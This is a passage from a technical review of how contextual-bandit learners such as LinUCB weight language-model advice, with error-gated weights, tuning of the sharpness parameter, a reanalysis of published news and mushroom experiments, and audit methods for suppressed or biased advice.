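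A weight that fades to zero guarantees ordinary LinUCB behaviour in the long run only if the sum of the weights over all rounds is finite. Pershin and colleagues argue that fading is enough, however bad the advice. Under the exponential schedule, or the power schedule with p above 1, the sum stays finite and real clicks can eventually outweigh the advice. Under the inverse schedule, the sum grows without limit, though slowly. If the advisor underrates an article and the learner stops showing it, the article's record receives only more advice, and its exploration bonus keeps shrinking.

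Some designs limit the influence of advice without reducing it over time. *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) uses a language model's beliefs to guide the search for good settings of an expensive system, such as a solar plant. It multiplies the search algorithm's score for each candidate by a factor between 0.1 and 1, depending on how plausible the model found that candidate. The factor stays the same throughout the search. Bad advice can reduce a good candidate's score by at most a factor of ten, and it never enters the data the algorithm learns from.

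### What the sharpness does

In the error-gated schedule, the weight falls to half of λ at

E = ln 2 / η ≈ 0.693 / η

and halves again with every further increase of that size. The table gives exp(−ηE), the fraction of the base weight that remains.

| Sharpness η | Half-weight error | E = 0.01 | E = 0.06 | E = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.970 | 0.835 | 0.472 |
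| 10 | 0.069 | 0.905 | 0.549 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.607 | 0.050 | 0.000004 |

An advisor that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and an error of 0.06 is within the range recorded in the news experiment. An error of 0.01 is unattainable in that experiment, but a perfect forecaster would have about that error on a site where 1% of readers click.

After their experiment with η = 10, Pershin and colleagues suggested values between 1 and 3. At these values, an advisor with an error of 0.06 keeps most of its weight, but an advisor that always answers 0.5 also keeps 47% to 78% of the base weight, so the gate protects the learner much less than at η = 10.

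A sharper weight also responds more to noise in the running error. For the advisor that forecasts 0.2, a single click raises the running error by 0.03, which multiplies the weight by 0.91 when η is 3, by 0.74 when it is 10 and by 0.22 when it is 50. When η is 50, the weight mostly reflects whether someone has clicked recently.

### The sharpness has units

E has units of reward squared, so η must have units of one over reward squared to make the exponent a pure number. A value of η that works for clicks can therefore be useless for other rewards.

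Pershin and colleagues' second test problem shows how large the effect can be. A learner decides whether to eat a mushroom. Eating it earns 5 points if it is edible and loses 35 if it is poisonous. Declining earns 5 points if the mushroom is poisonous and nothing otherwise. The advisor, GPT-4o-mini, switched between predicting −35 and +5 for the same option. The researchers used a constant weight on this problem, but we can easily work out what the gate would have done.

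With η = 10, the gate would shut out almost any advisor, however useful. An advisor that was always off by a single point would have a running error of 1 and keep 0.005% of its base weight λ. One miss of 40 points would add 0.05 × 1,600 = 80 to the running error. Even if every later prediction were perfect, the weight would then stay below half of λ for another 137 rounds, longer than the entire 100-round experiment.

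The simplest remedy is to divide all rewards and predictions by the range of the rewards, here 40. This is equivalent to dividing η by the range squared:

η_new = η / range² = 10 / 1,600 = 0.00625

The squared error at which the advice gets half weight becomes 111, which corresponds to typical misses of 10.5 points, or 26% of the range. On the click scale, η = 10 also gives the advice half weight when typical misses are 26% of the range.

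The range is a crude measure, because a single rare outcome can determine it. Two sites can also have the same range of 0 to 1 but very different noise. Dividing E by the variance of the rewards avoids both problems. On the news site, where the variance is 0.07, η = 10 is equivalent to a sharpness of 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 applied to the divided error. On a site where half of all readers click, the variance is 0.25, so the same 0.7 corresponds to η = 2.8. In the mushroom problem, each option needs its own variance, because the rewards for eating vary far more than those for declining. Statisticians can also estimate the scale from the data using the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes under each candidate scale.

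### Base weight and sharpness together

The weight at a single error isn't enough to determine both the base weight and η. At a running error of 0.07, a base weight of 0.3 with η = 10 gives a weight of 0.149, and so does a base weight of 0.184 with η = 3. The two pairs give different weights at other errors. When the error rises to 0.25, the first pair's weight drops to 0.025 and the second's to 0.087.

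It helps to split the running error into the noise floor F and the advisor's own excess error X:

λ exp(−ηE) = λ exp(−ηF) × exp(−ηX)

The highest weight any advisor can expect is λ exp(−ηF), which falls if the designer raises η without changing λ. When F = 0.066, keeping a perfect forecaster's weight at 0.1 requires a λ of 0.12 for η = 3, 0.19 for η = 10 and 2.7 for η = 50. Pershin and colleagues restrict λ to values below 1, which rules out the last combination.

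A designer who decides on the weights for a good and a bad advisor can solve for both settings:

η = ln(w_good / w_bad) / (E_bad − E_good)

λ = w_good × exp(η E_good)

### Other shapes

The bias-variance argument supports a weight that falls as the error grows, but not specifically an exponential one. The four rules in the next table all cross half of the base weight at an error of 0.10.

| Rule | E = 0.05 | E = 0.07 | E = 0.12 | E = 0.25 |
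|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Inverse error, 1/(1 + E/0.10) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Hard threshold at 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance band | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The inverse rule is closest in form to w*. It reduces the weight less at large errors than the exponential does. At ten times the error that halves the weight, the inverse rule leaves 9% of the base weight and the exponential leaves 0.1%. Both fall fastest near zero error, where differences in error matter least, so even a perfect forecaster loses weight to the noise floor. A hard threshold avoids this, but the weight jumps whenever a noisy running error crosses the threshold. A tolerance band keeps the weight almost flat up to a chosen error, then lowers it steeply but smoothly.

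Clinical statisticians have a developed version of the tolerance band. They often want to add patients from an earlier trial to a new trial's control group, but only if the two groups are similar. Jiang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials*, multiply the weight of the old data by an S-shaped function of a statistic T, which measures how much the groups differ:

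g(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(a + b ln T))

Here a and b are constants that set the position and steepness of the curve. The researchers fix them before the trial, in four steps:

1. Experts name the smallest difference δ that would make it wrong to combine the groups.
2. A computer simulates many trials in which the groups do not differ, and records T.
3. It simulates more trials in which they differ by δ in either direction.
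4. The researchers choose a and b so that g is 0.99 at a T typical of matching groups and 0.01 at a T typical of groups that differ by δ. They pick the exact percentiles by weighing the chance of detecting a real effect against the risk of a false positive.

In one simulation, a new trial with 25 control patients could borrow data from 50 earlier ones. Without borrowing, the trial detected a real treatment effect 66.3% of the time. With well-matched old data, the elastic prior raised this to 93.4%. With badly mismatched old data, it raised the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%, compared with 30% for a method that estimated its discount from the data. Jiang and colleagues explain that one old trial and one new trial provide only two observations for estimating a discount. A hard threshold performed about as well as the smooth curve, with 93.6% detection when the old data matched well and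 7.3% false positives when they matched badly.

The band can make a real effect harder to detect when the difference falls just inside it. In a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, where δ was 0.24 and the old response rate was 0.20 too high, the chance of detecting a real effect fell from 54.2% without borrowing to 48.4% with it. The researchers also argue that, with limited data, any method of borrowing sometimes accepts mismatched data by chance and so raises the rate of some kind of error.

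Two design choices carry over to a language model's advice. T divides the observed difference by the difference that chance alone would produce, so it has no units and already allows for noise. δ is a judgement about the problem, which people can discuss before they see any results. But the choice of curve is still hard to defend. The FDA calls the rate at which borrowing declines one of the main challenges for several adaptive methods, and says that the flexibility of elastic priors may make a particular function harder to justify. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, criticises the FDA's draft for not pointing companies to simulation-based criteria for choosing the curve, and recommends that companies specify the rule in advance and test it by simulation.

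### When partial trust does not pay

In some problems, the best response to advice is nearly all-or-nothing. In *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice*, Hsu and Tseng (2025) study a device that decides when to send updates. Waiting makes the receiver's information stale, sending costs energy, and a machine-learning system of unknown quality suggests when to send. They look for the best guarantees that hold even if an adversary controls the costs and the advice.

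Suppose sending can cost ten times as much at one moment as at another. By their formulas, a device that ignores the advice incurs at most about 10.5 times the lowest possible cost. With their intermediate setting of 0.5, it incurs at most 10.25 times the cost of following the advice, a negligible improvement, but its worst case doubles to 20.5 times the lowest possible cost. When costs vary this widely, the device should follow the advice completely if the advice has a good enough guarantee, and otherwise ignore it. If the sending cost is constant, partial trust improves the bound relative to following the advice more noticeably, from 1.58 to 1.27, but raises the worst case from 1.58 to 2.54.

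*Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. In a standard bound on the error, the best amount of synthetic data is either zero or infinite, depending on whether the mismatch between the sources is smaller than the variance term. The paper adds that such bounds can be very loose, and that with a fixed computing budget the best amount lies between these extremes.

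Neither result transfers directly to pseudo-observations. The learner averages advice with real outcomes, and under the mean squared error the best weight is above zero for any finite bias, though it may be tiny. Still, the exact weight matters less than its order of magnitude. In the example with 20 outcomes and 80 predictions, halving the best weight raises the mean squared error by 6%, and doubling it raises the error by 12%. A smooth gate therefore has little advantage over a well-placed threshold, except that its weight doesn't jump.

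### Choosing the sharpness from a pilot run

The elastic-prior procedure suggests a way to set the gate before the advice has any influence. The figures below are for the earlier example site, where half the articles have a click rate of 14% and the other half 1.2%.

1. Collect data without using the advice. For a small share of readers, show one of the five candidates at random, and store all five predictions and the outcome.

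2. Measure the bias. The average of forecast minus outcome estimates it, with a 90% margin of about 4.4 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2 points after 500. Hou and Wang recommend fixing a tolerance in advance and accepting an estimate as close enough only if the whole interval lies inside it. With a tolerance of 5 points and a measured bias of 1 point, 500 rounds would be enough and 100 would not. Low and high forecasts need separate checks, because opposite biases cancel in the average.

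3. Decide how large a bias makes the advice worthless. Since the total worth of the predictions can't exceed σ²/b², a bias of 0.3 makes any number of them worth less than one real outcome.

4. Simulate the running error for a good and a bad advisor. To do this, treat the forecasts, corrected for the measured bias, as the true click rates and draw artificial clicks from them. Then score both the corrected forecasts and a copy that is 0.3 too high. On the example site with β = 0.95, the running error averages 0.066 for the good advisor, with a standard deviation of 0.032, and 0.156 for the bad one. By the formula that Mukherjee gives for simulation error, 10,000 runs estimate any probability with a standard error of at most 0.005.

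5. Solve for η and λ. To give the good advisor a weight of 0.1 and the bad one 0.01, η has to be ln 10 / 0.09 ≈ 26 and λ about 0.54.

6. Multiply η by the standard deviation of the running error. The result here is 0.82, so the good advisor's weight would routinely swing by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To keep the product at 0.25, for swings of about a quarter, η can be at most 8, and the gate then only halves the bad advisor's weight. With β = 0.99, η can be about 18, and the gate cuts the weight to a fifth but responds more slowly to real changes.

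7. Replay the learner on pilot rounds that played no part in the earlier steps, with the chosen settings, with a few neighbouring ones, and with η = 0, which is a constant weight. The replay can use only those rounds in which the learner picks the article that the site actually showed, about one in five. Unless the gate earns clearly more clicks than the best constant weight, use the constant weight.

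## Checking whether the gate suppresses useful advice

Pershin and colleagues compared their gate with a constant weight, which did better. They concluded that the gate had given almost no weight to an advisor whose predictions were useful. A gate of this form can do that, but their published figures imply that the advice had more weight in the gated run than in the constant-weight run. The experiment was also too small to show which was better.

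### The two experiments

The researchers used two public datasets. MIND-small records which articles Microsoft News showed its users and which they clicked. The learner earned a reward of 1 when it picked an article the reader had clicked. UCI Mushroom, the source of the earlier mushroom problem, describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features, such as odour. The advisor was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each configuration ran once, for 100 rounds, with the same random seed. The table gives the total regret up to each round, so lower numbers are better.

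| Data | Prompt | Weight | Round 30 | Round 50 | Round 75 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | No advice | 0 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 32 |
| News | Generic | 0.1 | 11 | 18 | 26 | 35 |
| News | Task-specific | 0.1 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| News | Task-specific | Gate (λ = 0.3, η = 10) | 9 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Mushroom | No advice | 0 | 125 | 170 | 190 | 265 |
| Mushroom | Generic | 0.1 | 140 | 205 | 220 | 295 |
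| Mushroom | Generic, plus mushroom features | 0.1 | 180 | 205 | 305 | 365 |

On the news data, advice from the task-specific prompt cut regret by 19% when it was given a constant weight. When the gate set the weight, advice from the same prompt ended one point worse than no advice.

On the mushroom data, both runs with advice did worse than the run without it. But eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 points of regret, because it loses 35 points when declining would have earned 5. The run with the generic prompt did 30 points worse, which is less than one such mistake, and the run with the other prompt did 100 points worse, which equals two and a half.

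Pershin and colleagues did not run the gate on the mushroom data, but they expect it would have correctly lowered the weight. With rewards on that scale, however, a sharpness of 10 gives almost any advisor a weight near zero, so a low weight would not have shown that the gate could detect bad advice.

### The wording of the question

The generic prompt has the model predict the reward the learner would have received from each arm it did not play. The task-specific prompt includes the reader's earlier clicks and has the model estimate how likely this reader is to click each candidate. At the same constant weight, regret was 35 with the generic prompt and 26 with the task-specific one. Pershin and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the wording. They report that GPT-4o-mini responded to the generic prompt with hedged forecasts of 0.2 to 0.5, although readers clicked only about 7.6%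 of the candidates. But the generic prompt also differed in including the results of the last five rounds and needing two calls per round instead of one.

In a larger test on the same dataset, a reader's click history helped the model only when the question was about that reader. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave Claude Sonnet lists of up to five articles, one of which the reader had clicked. Given the reader's earlier clicks and asked which article this reader chose, the model was right for 38.1% of 1,000 lists and 38.6% of another 3,000. Random guesses would be right about 22% of the time. Given the same history but asked which article had the highest click rate, the model was right for only 30.4%.

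These results are also much stronger evidence than a single run of 100 rounds that a language model can give useful advice on this dataset. A gate that blocked such an advisor would lose clicks.

The mushroom failure may also have come from the question. Pershin and colleagues concluded that the advisor lacked usable knowledge of mushrooms, and left a direct question about safety for future work. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had already asked GPT-4o-mini whether mushrooms from this dataset were edible. Given one edible and one poisonous mushroom, its probabilities ranked the two correctly 89% of the time. The larger GPT-4o managed 99.6%. (The dataset is public, so both models may have seen it in training.)

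### "Good enough" and "perfect"

Pershin and colleagues explain the gate's poor result by saying that it cannot distinguish "good enough" advice from "perfect" advice and lowers the weight of both. This argument is sound in principle. The exponential weight starts to fall as soon as the error rises above zero, with no tolerance band for small errors. Clicks are random, so no advisor can reach zero error. The squared error also counts mistakes that leave the ranking of the articles unchanged, which do no harm to a site that follows the ranking.

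The earlier example site, with its popular and unpopular articles, shows the size of the effect. With λ = 0.3 and η = 10, the long-run weights would be:

| Advisor | Running error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States the true click rates | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Always states the average rate | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| Doubles the true click rates | 0.076 | 0.140 |

The gate cuts a perfect advisor's weight by almost half. It also gives slightly more weight to the constant forecast, which cannot distinguish between articles, than to the doubled forecasts, which rank the articles perfectly.

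Ren and colleagues tested language models on 31 datasets and found that their probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, even when the models ranked cases well. On the mushroom data, GPT-4o-mini's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average, so the reliability term of its Brier score is at least 0.29² ≈ 0.084. With η = 10 and rewards of 0 and 1, this term alone would cut the weight to at most 43% of its value, even though the model ranked 89% of pairs correctly.

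Still, halving a weight is far from ignoring the advice. In the previous section's example, using half the best weight raised the mean squared error by only 6%. The fault becomes serious when outcomes are noisier or the gate is sharper.

### The weight in the gated run

Pershin and colleagues report that the running error settled between 0.05 and 0.08, and that the weight fell from about 0.17 to below 0.02 by round 100. Under their formula, these two statements are incompatible. The reported errors give:

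0.3 × exp(−10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.18

0.3 × exp(−10 × 0.08) ≈ 0.13

The weight would drop below 0.02 only if the running error exceeded ln(15)/10 ≈ 0.27. If the error started at 0.08 and the advisor forecast 0.2 every time, it would take nine clicks in a row to raise the error above 0.27.

If the reported errors are right, the gated run gave each prediction 1.3 to 1.8 times as much weight as the run with the constant weight of 0.1. The ratio was even higher in the first rounds because the error record starts at zero. The poor result would then not be evidence that the gate suppressed anything, and could even mean that the advice had too much weight.

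If the reported final weight is right, something other than the published formula lowered it. A hybrid schedule, which also reduces the weight over time, could produce a weight of about that size, but Pershin and colleagues list this run as using the gate alone. Checking a log of the weights would resolve this.

The gated run was 2 points behind the constant-weight run after 30 rounds and 7 points behind after 75. In the last 25 rounds, each run added 11 points, so the gap did not grow. This weakly suggests that the gate was not silencing the advisor towards the end, since that would probably have widened the gap.

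The comparison also has a flaw that more rounds would not fix. The gated run had a base weight of 0.3 and the other run had a weight of 0.1, so the runs differ in how heavily they weight the advice as well as in the gating.

Nor does the low running error show that the advice was good, since a constant forecast of 7.6% would have scored about the same.

### A difference of seven clicks

The regret totals are easier to judge when converted into clicks, which requires an assumption about how regret was counted. The formal definition of regret uses expected rewards, but the dataset records only clicks, and the published totals are whole numbers. The researchers therefore probably counted one point of regret for each round in which the reader had clicked one of the five candidates and the learner picked another. If so, the learner's clicks equal the number of rounds in which the reader had clicked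 a candidate, minus the regret.

If the news data's usual rate of 38% holds for these 100 rounds, 38 of them had a clickable article. The table supports this figure. Assuming all four runs had the same readers, at least 11 of the first 30 rounds had a clickable article, because the run with the generic prompt lost 11 points in those rounds. The same reasoning for the other three intervals brings the total to at least 37.

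| Run on the news data | Regret | Implied clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific prompt, constant weight | 26 | 12 |
| No advice | 32 | 6 |
| Task-specific prompt, gate | 33 | 5 |
| Generic prompt, constant weight | 35 | 3 |
| Random choice, on average | 30.4 | 7.6 |

The learner without advice did no better than random choice, so the whole experiment took place within the cold start. Random choice would also produce results like these fairly often, with 12 or more clicks in 6% of runs and 5 or fewer in 20%. The chance that at least one of four independent random runs would reach 12 clicks is 23%. The seven-click gap between the constant weight and the gate has a standard error of about four clicks.

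The click counts contain one possible sign that the advisor has skill. In the run with the constant weight, readers clicked about 12% of the articles shown, and a constant forecast of 12% would have scored about 0.106. Pershin and colleagues report a running error of 0.05 to 0.08 for that run too, so the advisor may have done better than a constant forecast. In the gated run, with five clicks, a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.048, as good as the best reported value.

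### Logs, equal weights and repeated runs

The easiest check is to log the running error and the weight in every round. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) does something similar for a gate that controls how much a language model's scores guide a search for good molecules. The gate can use the scores alone, use them together with the model's stated confidence, or drop them. The paper plots the probability of each option over time, so readers can see when the gate shifted toward dropping the scores.

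A designer of the news site should also run a second copy of the learner that receives the real clicks but no pseudo-observations, and log which article it would have shown. If the two copies nearly always agree, the advice has little effect, whatever its weight.

The next check compares the gate with a constant weight equal to the gate's average, which would be roughly 0.16 for the news experiment. If the gate does worse than this constant, it is lowering the weight at the wrong times. If it only matches the constant, adjusting the weight by measured error does not improve the results, and any difference from other constant weights comes from how much weight the advice gets on average.

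*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) reports such a comparison for a gate that decides when to ask for advice. An agent learned simple tasks in a grid world, over 20 seeds of 60 episodes each, with two sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 as advisors. On one task, the gate with the smaller advisor raised the average return from 0.093 to 0.122. The researchers also tested two schedules that made the same number of requests, one early in each episode and the other at random times. The gate's lead over the early schedule was 0.010 ± 0.018 with the smaller advisor and 0.009 ± 0.017 with the larger one. It clearly beat random timing only with the smaller advisor, by 0.019 ± 0.018. On a second task, the gate did not help. The amount of advice and its early arrival could explain most of the gain.

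The same study measured how much good advice a safety filter rejects. The filter blocks an advised action unless it is close to the best one by the learner's own estimates. In tests where some of the advice was deliberately corrupted, the filter let through about 65% of the correct advice and 47% of the corrupted advice. Even with half of the advice corrupted, switching the filter off raised the return by 0.022 ± 0.022 on one task and 0.026 ± 0.015 on the other.

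All of these comparisons need repeated runs. Pershin and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one seed and say that error bars need at least five seeds. If the difference between two runs of 100 rounds has a standard deviation of four clicks, five pairs of runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about five clicks. For the same chance of detecting a difference of three clicks, about 14 pairs are needed, and for one click, about 125. Both runs in a pair should use the same readers in the same order, and different pairs should use different readers.

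### Feeding the gate advice that is known to be good

Gated advice may have little effect because the advice is poor or because the gate is too strict. To find out which, a designer can replace the advisor with an artificial one known to give good advice and check whether the gate lets that advice through.

Chen and colleagues ran this check on a dataset of molecules where the language model's scores were biased. The search reached a quality score of 0.9428 without advice. With artificial high-quality scores, it reached 0.9460 when the scores had a fixed influence and 0.9456 when they passed through the gate. The gate preserved most of the gain, but the gain was tiny, and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

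Recorded news data make this test easy because they show which article each reader clicked. The designer could build an advisor that gives the clicked article the highest forecast in 40% of lists, about as often as Claude Sonnet did, and run it once with the gate and once at a constant weight. A second version of the advisor could halve every forecast, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If halving the forecasts loses more clicks with the gate than at the constant weight, the gate is penalising the scale of the forecasts.

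### Letting some advice through at random

On a live site, nobody knows what the suppressed advice would have achieved. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study this problem for an AI agent that can act alone or ask for support, such as a person's help or a database query. They define the missed-support error as the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, among all the cases in which support would have improved its output:

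missed-support error = (helpful support not used) / (all cases where support would have helped)

The agent finds out whether support helps only when it asks for it. The algorithm gives each case a score for how likely support is to help, and always asks when the score reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks with a small probability μ. Each helpful case found this way stands for 1/μ helpful cases, most of which went unobserved.

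Suppose that 300 of 1,000 cases reach the threshold and support helps in 60 of them. With μ = 0.1, the agent also asks in about 70 of the other 700 cases, and support helps in 3 of those. These 3 represent about 30 helpful cases, 27 of which the agent handled alone. The estimated missed-support error is therefore 27/90, or 30%. Because this estimate rests on only three observations, it could easily be wrong by half.

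The algorithm uses the same weighting to move the threshold until the error approaches a chosen target. Kiyani and colleagues prove a bound on the error that holds for any sequence of cases, but it is loose. With μ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is still about 10 percentage points above the target after 35,000 cases in which support would have helped. In their experiments on medical diagnosis, table queries, household planning and mathematics, the error converged to the target. They tried values of μ from 0.05 to 0.7 and found that larger values gave steadier control of the error but more requests for support.

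Kiyani and colleagues can compare the agent's answers with and without support for the same case, but a reader of the news site sees only one of the two articles it might have shown, so the site must instead estimate the average loss. It could run two learners side by side, one with the gate and one with a higher constant weight. When the learners pick different articles, the site would toss a coin to decide which one to show.

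Suppose that the learners disagree in 20% of rounds and that, in those rounds, readers click 10% of the articles picked with the constant weight and 6% of those picked with the gate. The gate is then losing 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 clicks per round, or eight per 1,000 readers. The site would need about 7,200 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting this. If it followed the constant-weight learner in only 10% of the disagreements, to limit the risk from bad advice, it would need about 24,000. (This measures only the immediate loss. To find out how advice affects later learning, the site would have to give each learner its own group of readers.)

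The random choice must not depend on the running error. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, a study of when an AI agent should use extra computation on a decision. Many systems do so when the model is uncertain. The researchers instead chose moments by coin toss and compared outcomes with and without the extra computation, starting from the same point. On a fact-checking task, greater uncertainty went with a smaller benefit for the model Phi-3.5 (correlation −0.16) and a larger one for Llama 3.1 (+0.43). Data collected only at uncertain moments could have hidden this reversal. Where the signal was strong, a gate that used it in the wrong direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points and did worse than no extra computation.

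Calibration gating assumes that advice helps less when the running error is high. The site can test this by sorting the coin-toss rounds by the running error at the time. If the constant-weight learner's advantage is as large when the error is high as when it is low, the gate is reacting to noise, and a lower η would recover some of the lost clicks.

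## Checking whether the gate lets harmful advice through

A gate can also fail by letting bad advice through. If the running error stays low while part of the advice is bad, the learner receives the bad part at nearly full weight, and the logged weights look normal.

### Articles the site rarely shows

Pershin and colleagues measure the advisor's error on the article the site shows, then apply the resulting weight to the forecasts for the other four. If the advisor overrates an article, the learner soon shows it, and the estimate falls when readers don't click. But the learner shows an underrated article less often, so it gets few real outcomes to correct the mistake.

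Suppose the site shows an article in 1% of rounds, and the article receives a prediction with a weight of 0.1 in each remaining round. After 1,000 rounds, the article has 10 real outcomes and advice equivalent to 990 × 0.1 = 99 outcomes. The advice makes up 99/109, or about 91%, of the article's record. It also shrinks the uncertainty bonus to about a third of what it would be with only the 10 real outcomes.

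This can shut out a good article. Suppose a breaking story that 20% of readers click has held the place for almost all of those 1,000 rounds, and then goes out of date. Two of the remaining candidates have had ten showings each:

- The underrated article has a true click rate of 12%, but the advisor predicts 2%. It received one click in its ten showings.
- The ordinary article has a true click rate of 4%, which the advisor predicts correctly. It received no clicks.

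The table gives each article's total (estimate plus bonus) in the simplest form of LinUCB, where the context is the number 1 and the ridge penalty is 1. The exploration constant α is 0.1.

| How the learner uses the advice | Underrated article | Ordinary article | Shown next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.121 | 0.030 | Underrated |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.046 | Ordinary |
| Weight 0.1, bonus from real outcomes only | 0.057 | 0.066 | Ordinary at first |
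| Weight 0.1, total capped at 7 outcomes | 0.087 | 0.039 | Underrated |

With a plain weight of 0.1, the learner shows the ordinary article and will probably never return to the underrated one. The ordinary article's total settles near 0.04, while the underrated article's gradually falls towards the advisor's 0.02. The site loses 8 clicks per 100 readers for as long as both articles are available.

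The running error does not reveal the advisor's bias on the underrated article, because the advisor's forecasts for the ordinary article are perfect. Even if the site kept showing the underrated article in 1% of rounds, the bias of 0.1 would add only 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 to the average error. At a sharpness of 10, that lowers the weight by 0.1%.

A model of online marketplaces gives a sense of how misleading a partial record can be. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller who sometimes passes off poor goods as good ones. The platform keeps an honesty score, an exponentially weighted average like the running error. An honest description of a poor item always counts towards the score, but a lie counts only if someone detects it. If the seller lies about a share u of the poor items and each lie has a chance γ of detection, the score settles at

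(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies half the time and has a 30% risk of detection has a long-run score of 0.77, so more data would not correct the score. In calibration gating, the chance of detecting a bad forecast is the chance that the learner plays the arm, and the learner is least likely to play the arms the advisor underrates.

### Freeing an underrated article

The site can collect the missing evidence by showing a random candidate in, for example, 5% of rounds. Each of the five candidates then appears in at least 1% of rounds, however low its estimate. If one candidate is the underrated article and four are ordinary, this yields about 3 fewer clicks per 1,000 readers than always showing the best one, while a learner that keeps showing an ordinary article gets 80 fewer.

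The site has to use the random showings to check the advisor article by article. The showings alone are not enough, since the article in the example already appeared in 1% of rounds. In 50 random showings, an article would average one click if its click rate were 2% and six if it were 12%. If the site drops the advice for any article with a 2% forecast that gets four or more clicks, it will catch the underrated article 87% of the time and wrongly drop accurate forecasts about 2% of the time. Collecting 50 random showings of an article takes about 5,000 rounds, so for short-lived articles the site would have to pool the results by topic.

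Samani and Atkeson recommend inverse-probability weighting, the method that Kiyani and colleagues used to estimate the missed-support error. On the news site, an error on an article with a 1% chance of being shown would count 100 times. With β = 0.95, one click on the underrated article would raise the running error enough to shut the gate for dozens of rounds. Weighted errors should therefore go into a long-run average kept for auditing.

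Squared error is a poor test for this fault, even when averaged over a long run. With one underrated and four ordinary candidates, the weighting raises the average squared error from 0.039 to 0.054, but only 0.002 of that increase comes from the advisor's bias. The rest comes from the greater randomness of clicks on more popular articles. Averaging the forecast minus the outcome separately for each article measures the bias directly.

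A designer can also prevent advice from shrinking the uncertainty bonus by having the learner compute the bonus from a second copy of the matrix A_a that contains only real observations. In the example, the learner still tries the ordinary article first, but that article's bonus falls with each showing, and the learner shows the underrated article within about a dozen rounds. After 10,000 rounds in the same proportions, this remedy would no longer be enough. The underrated article would have 990 outcomes' worth of advice in its record, an estimate of 0.029 and a bonus of 0.010. Its total of 0.039 would be just below the ordinary article's click rate.

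Capping the total weight of advice for each article works at any age. A shared bias does not average out, so any number of predictions with a bias of 0.1 is worth at most about 7 real outcomes on this site. With that cap, the one real click in ten showings is enough to put the underrated article ahead.

Some safeguards protect only against overrating. As Pershin and colleagues describe it, LOLA computes two upper estimates for each option, one with the advice and one without, and uses the lower. Advice can't raise an article's estimate above the one based on real clicks alone, but it can still lower it. For the underrated article, the estimate is 0.037 with the advice and 0.121 without, so LOLA uses 0.037.

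### Random errors and systematic errors

How much harm bad advice does depends on whether the errors cancel out. Bayley and colleagues tested this with the earlier vaccine survey and two others, one in which Americans chose between two would-be immigrants and one in which they chose among three holiday destinations. The researchers reduced each travel choice to a pair by randomly dropping one of the two unchosen destinations. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 to generate answers in the respondents' place. They then corrupted up to 70% of the answers, by flipping them or replacing them with random ones, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. The table adds higher flip rates to the earlier figures for GPT-4o's answers about vaccines.

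| Answers flipped | Signal left | Change in regret, 1,000 answers | Change in regret, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 20% | 60% | −5.1% | −9.5% |
| 40% | 20% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | 0% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | −40% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

The second column follows from the formula in the same paper. Each flipped answer cancels an unflipped one, so flipping a share p leaves 1 − 2p of the signal. At 40%, a fifth of the signal remained and the advice still helped. At 50%, the answers were random, and the learner did worse because it treated 10,000 of them as real choices. The advice pointed in the wrong direction only above 50%.

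Random replacement and flipping lie largely on one scale. With two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time, so replacing a share p of the answers flips only p/2 of them. Bayley and colleagues conclude that random replacement is much milder than flipping, because it never made the learner do worse than it did without advice. But they replaced at most 70% of the answers, which is equivalent to flipping 35%, and GPT-4o's vaccine answers still helped when 40% were flipped.

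Both sweeps mostly test random errors up to 50% corruption, because the corruption did not depend on the question's content. A model's unaltered answers did harm in 7 of the 36 combinations of model, survey and number of answers, and systematic errors are the likelier explanation there. All 7 are in the three rows below, where positive numbers mean more regret and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

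| Model and survey, no added noise | 1,000 answers | 3,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, immigration | −0.9% ± 1.8 | +1.0% ± 2.1 | +1.4% ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1, travel | +1.3% ± 1.1 | +1.4% ± 1.9 | −0.8% ± 0.9 |
| Qwen 3, travel | +1.4% ± 1.0 | +2.4% ± 1.9 | +2.5% ± 2.6 |

The interval excludes zero in only three of the seven cases, so the evidence that unaltered advice did harm is fairly weak. The harm was also small, with a largest increase of 2.5%.

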